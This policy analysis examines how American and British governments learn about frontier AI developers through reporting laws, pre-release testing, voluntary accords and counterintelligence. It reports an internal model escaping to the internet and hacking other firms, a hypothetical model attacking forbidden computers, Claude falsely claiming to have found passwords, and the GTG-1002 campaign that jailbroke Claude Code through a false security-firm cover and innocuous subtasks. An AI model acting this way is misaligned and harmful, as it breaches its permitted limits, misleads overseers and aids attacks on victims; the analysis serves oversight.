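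The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and later proposed making them quarterly, but it never finalized that rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Even if he had kept it, the adviser would not have had an answer, because the order did not require companies to report how much of their research was done by AI.

A president could again use the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers, provided Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The Commerce Department has long used the Act to make companies answer surveys about industries that matter to defence, and a survey on automated research could use the Institute for Progress's questions. Companies might sue, however. Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress wrote the law to secure supplies in an emergency, not for routine oversight of AI.

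Subpoenas are poorly suited to answering the adviser's question. The CIA has no power to issue them, and federal prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas only in a criminal investigation. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports on their business, and in 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and their large investors to report on their partnerships. But the process takes months, and the law limits how the commission may share trade secrets.

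Congressional committees have broader subpoena powers, and Democrats will control them in both chambers from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have said they want. One entry shows that information given to Congress may not reach even its own intelligence specialists. According to Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, its Republican chairman kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel in December 2026. Himes wanted to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

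Government agencies can also require disclosure in their contracts. The Defense Department could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its safety tests and promised to report security breaches. This gives officials some influence over companies that want the business, but a developer can decline the contract if the terms are too demanding. A contract for a finished model might not cover the experimental systems a company uses in its own research.

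### Reports to state governments

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, states have imposed the main reporting duties. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

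| Measure | Status | What developers must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Large training runs, security of weights, safety-test results | US Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; serious incidents | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | New York state, with an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
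| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; serious incidents, within 72 hours | US Commerce Department for the risk summaries |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in Congress, June 2026 | Internal models that can speed up or automate AI research, among other things | Federal government |

The state laws would help the adviser very little. Neither requires disclosure specific to automated research, according to the Institute for Progress. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they don't have to. A state emergency office also lacks access to the secret intelligence on foreign developers that might show whether a report was unusual.

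The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest of the federal bills to the adviser's question, but its wording may leave a gap. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company automating its research would normally instruct its models to do the work, and the bill, read literally, might not cover a model that did so only when told to. Congress could fix this by deleting "when unprompted."

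Employees are another lawful source. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen these protections nationwide. With such protection, a researcher could tell officials that her company had removed human checks from its automated research, if she reasonably believed this was dangerous. But she might not be covered if she reported only that the research was going very fast.

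### British law

British agencies face fewer formal barriers at home than US agencies do. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a warrant to intercept a British company's communications on national security grounds, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Britain has no direct equivalent of Executive Order 12333's ban on collecting foreign intelligence to learn about US persons' domestic activities.

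In practice, a minister would struggle to justify a warrant to find out how capable a law-abiding developer's next model is. Interception has to be necessary and proportionate, and officials must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Usually they could ask the company. British law is also stricter than section 702 on one point. If GCHQ has intercepted communications in bulk, it generally needs a further warrant to pick out the content of messages from someone it knows to be in the British Isles. American campaigners want a similar rule for the FBI.

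Britain has no counterpart to SB 53, so UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation to learn about unreleased models. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires investors to notify the government before they buy control of certain AI companies, and ministers can demand information about the deal. The duty to notify doesn't arise if a developer's owners stay the same.

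## What American and British developers show governments before release

No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a model before releasing it, but several of the largest do. CAISI and UK AISI have tested unreleased models since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump invited developers to submit their most capable models to the NSA as well. This access is the best lawful source on what unreleased American models can do, but it comes late in development and the tests mostly concern hacking. Developers have reason to wonder what would happen if they refused access.

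### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. Britain founded UK AISI the same year, and it was soon regularly testing new models from leading developers, whose participation was also voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

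The two institutes still published some results. In November 2024, they released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after the model came out. The report covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked, which is a wider range of subjects than the 2026 order requires.

Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them. Meta has published the weights of many of its models. Officials can download such a model on the day it comes out, but by then its developer can no longer withdraw it.

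### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

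A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps. While still working on a model, the developer asks the government whether it is covered. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA director decides whether the model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, and the public normally gets the model after them.

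The 30 days therefore end when the developer releases the model to its partners, although news reports often describe them as ending with the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, 60 days before the public. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering a week of access.

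The licensing clause also applies to only one section of the order. Under the clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or advance approval for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a legal basis for blocking a release, but the clause does not stop them from using other laws.

The order also requires protections for developers' trade secrets and against insider leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many companies' models together in federal systems could attract hackers. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

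### The framework and its participants

The administration finished the framework on time but has not published it. A White House official confirmed its completion in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

Accounts differ on how much developers knew beforehand. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text.

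More than a dozen companies sent representatives to that briefing, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told them that the framework covered only closed models and that the government would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight ones for now. This exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because if an open-weight model turns out to be good at hacking, agencies will have had no extra time to fix the software it can attack.

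There is no public list of participants, and neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and found the process "productive", CBS News reported. Anthropic has said it is coordinating with the government on access to its Mythos 5.1 model, which suggests it participates too. Meta attended the August briefing, but that doesn't show it agreed to submit its models.

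British access has become less certain. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, attributes this to a senior US official and another person who knew of the request. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models.

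Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested Astra. British officials may now have to wait for Washington's permission to find out what the best American models can do, even when the developer is willing to share.

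### How voluntary is it?

The US government can make business harder for a developer that refuses a request. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth later boasted on social media that his department had "kicked" Anthropic out of its building "forever" (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

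That dispute was about how the Pentagon could use finished models, not about testing new ones. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so four months later the order in effect invited Anthropic to show its most sensitive models to part of the department that had expelled it. Other developers could see how the government might treat them if they quarreled with it openly.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that described the review of new models as voluntary. Ten days later, the government used its power more directly when the Commerce Department imposed an export control that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials in practice decided who could use it.

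Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the result a "soft compliance system", according to 高. She thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Before the August briefing, five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it uses to evaluate models and why it restricted Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace shifting instructions with published rules.

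More charitably, officials may have been improvising until they had a regular procedure, since both interventions came before the framework existed. Developers might well prefer a review with a known time limit to a sudden export control. The test will be whether the government lets a developer release a covered model after the 30 days even if officials dislike the results, and there is no public case of this so far.

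Pressure probably gets the government access to more models, but it may also make developers less candid. A company that fears an export control has reason to submit its model but share as little else as possible.

### The September accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work.

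According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government did not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method. The auditors report to the company's board committee, so officials would learn of a problem only if the company or its auditor chose to tell them. Still, the accord could eventually produce better information than the NSA's tests about models still in training, because an auditor who examines controls during training can see a model months before it is ready for release.

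Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further earlier that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to "embedded" outside evaluators who would work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch how researchers use internal models but, like the auditors, would not work for the government.

Evaluators' independence is also limited. They have less power than the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company that chooses its own evaluator can replace it the next year. Officials could reduce this problem by asking to hear from evaluators directly, with the company's consent, but neither the accord nor the order provides for this.

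### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among others. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Stephen Miller took over the second post from Susie Wiles on 6 November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*

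The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. Clayton said on 17 October that his main concern was how companies report incidents and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He gave the example of a test in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He wanted "candid and comprehensive" discussions with companies so that the government would know about each advance.

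As intelligence director, Clayton oversees the agencies that spy on Chinese companies, and as head of the Force he can ask American companies for information. If they answer, he will be one of the few officials with the information to compare American and foreign developers.

But companies may hesitate to answer because prosecutors are also involved. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI that includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A developer whose model has broken into another company's network would want to know whether a voluntary report could lead to a criminal case. Clayton's statement that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" gives companies' lawyers a reason to review every report before it goes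 out. A mandatory system would need clear rules on whether prosecutors can use what companies report.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also moved closer to the White House. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. If the critics are right, intelligence analysts would suffer too, because they would be comparing Chinese models with edited American results.

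### What a month of testing can show

Pre-release access is most informative about hacking, because testers can set a model a task with a clear result, such as breaking into a particular machine, and compare its score with those of earlier models. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS argues that officials should also consider chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and a model's ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he writes, the government could miss dangers besides hacking until they appear.

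It is harder to learn how a model will behave than what it is able to do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results often say little about situations unlike the test. Rare behaviour is a particular problem. Suppose a model attacks computers it was told to leave alone in one run out of 1,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

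1 − 0.999^*n*

which reaches 95% only after about 3,000 runs. If each run took two hours and testers could do 20 at once, they would need 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. That is over a third of the longest window the order offers, for one kind of misbehaviour in one setting.

During the same 30 days, agencies will also want to use a model that is strong at hacking to find flaws in American software before anyone else does. Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. He wants longer access, and clear expectations of what a company will do about the findings before it releases the model more widely.

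Internal models are a bigger gap. Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, wants the NSA to consider them even if the developer never plans to release them. The order allows a developer to ask about a model still under development, but it counts the government's access period back from the date the developer plans to share the model with partners. If the developer has no such plan, the period never begins. A company could use a model to speed up its research for a year without the order requiring it to tell the NSA.

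Testing a model also reveals little about how its developer made it. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the framework may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and their own safety tests. The answers could be more useful to an analyst than the test scores, because they would help her judge whether a Chinese company could repeat the result. But a developer could decline to answer, or describe its methods too vaguely to be useful.

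### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its research AI now does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Officials have few better public measures of how fast AI research is being automated, but they have to take this one largely on trust, because Anthropic chose the definition, holds the records and used its own models to rate the work.

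Errors in the ratings could matter a good deal. Let *s* be the true share of work that Claude led. Suppose the rating model recognises 95% of that work but also wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the work that people led. The reported share would then be

0.95*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)

Setting this equal to 26% gives a true share of about 19%. But such a high error rate is unlikely, because if the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of people's work in February, the company would have reported at least 10% then, and it reported under 1%. A constant error rate therefore can't explain most of the increase. A change in the rating model or in the kinds of work it rated could still explain it, and an agency would need Anthropic's records to rule that out.

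Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research was going. If a fixed research programme consisted of equally long tasks that had to happen one after another, and Claude did 26% of them instantly, the programme would take 74% as long and so go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Supervision takes time, which would reduce the gain. But Claude might also run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and this calculation leaves those out.

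The government could check the index without reviewing all of Anthropic's work. If security-cleared researchers rated a random sample of 200 pieces of work themselves, they could estimate Claude's share to within about six percentage points. They would need access to internal project records and an agreed definition of "leads", and Executive Order 14409 provides for neither. Repeating the check every few months would show whether the trend was real, and running it at OpenAI and Google would allow a comparison that no company can make alone.

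### Should the tests be secret?

Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that an intelligence agency now judges the most powerful American models in private. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Smaller companies and outside researchers can't tell where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Since the government also helps choose the trusted partners, it could favour some companies over others without anyone noticing.

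There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, and Hickok acknowledges part of this argument. A foreign intelligence service that saw the questions could work out which attacks the NSA knows how to detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the questions. The White House has argued that tests related to national security may contain classified information.

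But critics have mostly asked for documents other than the NSA's test questions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal agencies in September after requesting records about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It later narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse. Releasing these would not require the NSA to reveal its questions. A White House spokesperson said, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

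Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. For one of the records, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", the government cited three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for classified material. This seems inconsistent with officials' earlier position that the framework was unclassified, unless the document includes some classified passages. Another exemption mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice, which seems a weak reason to withhold a finished text whose details officials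 have discussed with a dozen companies.

The secrecy also gives large developers an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up that wasn't at the briefing can't easily judge whether to join a scheme whose terms it hasn't read.

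The administration also asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to news from June cited by Hickok. CAISI still published its report on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 after that, so the request may have applied only to American models or taken effect later. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

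The administration could publish the framework, the list of participants and the date of each review while keeping the tests and detailed scores secret. It could also give the full results to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members already read classified material.

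## Cooperation between developers and agencies against foreign spying

Companies report foreign spying to the government to get help stopping it, but their reports also provide intelligence. An agency can learn what a rival lacks from the files an intruder searched for, and what it may now have from the files the intruder copied. If a Chinese developer stole an American training method in March and released a much better model in August, an analyst who knew of the theft would attribute less of the improvement to the developer's own research. The reports also give agencies a lawful way to learn about American developers, because the FBI may investigate foreign spies at a company even though it may not spy on the company's research.

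### The channels

A developer that suspects an employee or finds a strange login can call its nearest FBI field office and hand over network records, camera footage and names. Agents can get warrants to search homes and personal devices, which a company cannot do. They can also warn a company that a foreign service has approached one of its engineers.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to help companies and government defend AI systems. Companies can send it signs of an intrusion, and the center can tell them which tools foreign hackers are using, sometimes drawing on intercepted communications. But the NSA also evaluates developers' unreleased models, so a company may hesitate to tell the agency about a serious breach.

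Companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The article calls for official guidance like antitrust regulators' 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

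Agencies can show classified reports to company employees who hold security clearances. These employees can explain technical details that an analyst might miss, but they can't repeat what they read to uncleared colleagues. A security chief might learn that a foreign intelligence service controls one of the company's contractors but be unable to tell the manager who could cut off the contractor's access.

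Cooperation depends heavily on whether a company chooses to report an intrusion. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The FBI might have reached the same conclusion, but it could have compared the intrusion with others first.

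### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a hacking group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, and informed victims and the authorities.

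The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic's records of GTG-1002's activity would be valuable to an intelligence agency, even though the group was not trying to steal Claude. Investigators normally reconstruct an attack from traces on the victims' computers. In this case, the hackers typed their instructions into an American company's system, so the records could also reveal plans that failed and targets that never noticed an attack.

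Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It did not publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this, and some security researchers criticised it for that. Anthropic could see directly what the hackers did with Claude, so its account of the attack is more reliable than its claim about who sponsored them.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of distillation in February 2026. In a memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Reuters report in The News. Mahmood (2026) writes in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that OpenAI also reported suspicious activity by other Chinese companies and university laboratories, some of which had used its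 models to filter training data and imitate human feedback. Mahmood, who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, quotes the memo repeatedly but takes his figures for accounts and queries from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three developers.

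| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Account data, network infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

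Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

An analyst could learn more from the prompts than from the totals. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the prompts revealed in advance which skills MiniMax wanted that model to have. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's grading prompts suggest that it was using Claude to score another model's answers during training. The names of individual researchers could also help a CIA officer decide whom to approach.

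DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, a rough benchmark for these numbers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than a fifth of that number, and MiniMax's 13 million were about 16 times it. MiniMax therefore plausibly collected enough to affect its model substantially, but the evidence that DeepSeek did is weaker. Either company may have discarded most of the answers, or used other accounts that Anthropic missed.

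In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He wrote in a memo that the government had information about the campaigns, and promised to tell American developers which foreign actors were involved and what methods they used. If that information came from the developers, the memo does little to confirm their claims, because the government would be repeating them.

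A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the same month could produce better evidence. According to Just Security, it would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the attackers and document any help from foreign governments. Officials would also report to Congress and provide yearly updates for three years. The article supports sanctions but acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures from the companies making the accusations.

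### Companies' reasons to allege theft

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its post to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It wrote that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but published no measurement of this. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused companies had responded by publication. A commentary from Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, presents the accusations as part of a new round of American technology controls.

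The word "theft" is also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. It complains that the Chinese developers used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on Chinese customers. That is serious if true, but the developers paid for answers and did not copy Claude's weights.

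The accusations may still be true. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own systems, and an agency could check this by comparing the companies' records. The more general problem is that a company has good reason to publicise distillation, since it implies that rivals need its models, and to keep quiet about a careless administrator or a corrupt employee. Agencies that rely on voluntary reports may therefore hear too much about distillation and too little about break-ins.

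### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says cameras had filmed one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates. He was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty.

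Officials had not publicly alleged a state sponsor by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, cited the case in a warning about espionage but did not call it state-sponsored, Asianet Newsable reported. OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to a BBC report carried by the Greek site Dnews. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting conversations but not with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets.

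In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said Alfozan had secretly recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings while in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. They also said he had photographed a confidential document about a business partnership and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

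The contacts may have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was prominent in Saudi technology circles and had hosted a round table that the kingdom's communications minister attended, according to a Financial Times report cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. His lawyer denies that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

The week before a bail hearing on 24 November for the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the hearing, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on bail, saying, "There is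 no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi connections, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Evidence that he had given a recording to an official would greatly strengthen the case for espionage.

The investigation needed both OpenAI and the FBI. OpenAI identified the employee and then, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, referred the matter to the FBI. Investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, which OpenAI could not have searched by itself. Prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. If those meetings were his main interest, the recordings would be more useful to someone negotiating with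 OpenAI than to someone training a rival model.

### The claim that every developer has been penetrated

Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI's security risks, claimed in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Gladstone's interviewees included researchers and executives at AI developers, intelligence officers, hackers, lawyers and special forces operators.

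Interviews like these are good evidence of weak security, because engineers can describe which protections are missing, but much weaker evidence that a theft has already happened. Staff may never have seen a successful theft, and intelligence officers who know of one may not be allowed to describe it. Mahmood repeats a joke from Gladstone's report, in which researchers at one American developer call it "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China is probably spying on everything it does. The joke shows that the researchers were worried, but not whether they had a particular incident in mind.

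US intelligence agencies use "almost certainly" for probabilities of 95–99%. If there were five frontier developers and the break-ins were independent, being 95% sure that China had penetrated all five would require being about 99% sure of each, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. The break-ins would not be independent, because the same Chinese agencies would be behind them, so the required confidence in each is somewhat lower. That is still a very high level of confidence for a claim based on interviews, though Gladstone may not have meant the phrase in this official sense.

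The claim is more plausible if "penetrated" only means that someone at each company has passed information to China, which would not show that China has any company's model weights. The firmest public case involves one engineer at one company. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of AI documents in 2022 and 2023, including some about how Google's data centres worked.

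### Calls for a stronger response

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials argued that the government was doing too little to protect AI developers. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He blamed the shift of resources to counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said counterintelligence now had to cover a broader range of targets, especially private companies.

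The witnesses had experience but no longer worked in government, so they may not know about secret work that agencies started recently. But one gap is publicly visible. Defense One found no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum technology. Recent executive orders on quantum computing instruct the FBI and the intelligence community to protect that research from foreign spies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI does tell agencies to protect advanced models from theft. A dedicated framework could at least settle which agency a developer should call first.

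David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, offered a more detailed plan in later testimony to the committee. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* recommends a standing agreement under which agencies would give frontier developers classified warnings and help with investigations and staff vetting. In return, the developers would meet serious standards for monitoring their systems and limiting access to their most sensitive files. The intelligence community would lead a formal programme to identify which other technology companies foreign spies are likely to target.

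Feith thinks agencies often notice an important start-up only after it has won a defence contract or suffered a break-in. He wants them to offer help once a company's technology passes a "counterintelligence threshold", with stronger obligations if it later receives classified information or sensitive contracts. This sensibly avoids imposing military-style security on every start-up. But Feith does not specify where the threshold should be, and agencies would struggle to tell when a company had passed it because the law limits what information they can collect about private American research.

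### Suspicion of Chinese-born staff

Mahmood told Congress that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He added that most of them are probably Chinese citizens, whom Chinese law requires to help the state's intelligence work. China can also coerce researchers by threatening their families at home. But the 38% figure comes from a 2022 survey of where researchers studied, so it doesn't estimate how many spy, and the legal duty doesn't show that anyone has complied.

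Screening such a large group would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 Chinese-educated researchers are spies, and a check detects 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about two spies and 50 innocent researchers.

The Justice Department ran a similar programme, the China Initiative, from 2018. It ended the programme in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had alleged ethnic bias. If developers repeated that experience, they could lose researchers they need, and Chinese staff might stop reporting approaches from Beijing for fear of becoming suspects themselves.

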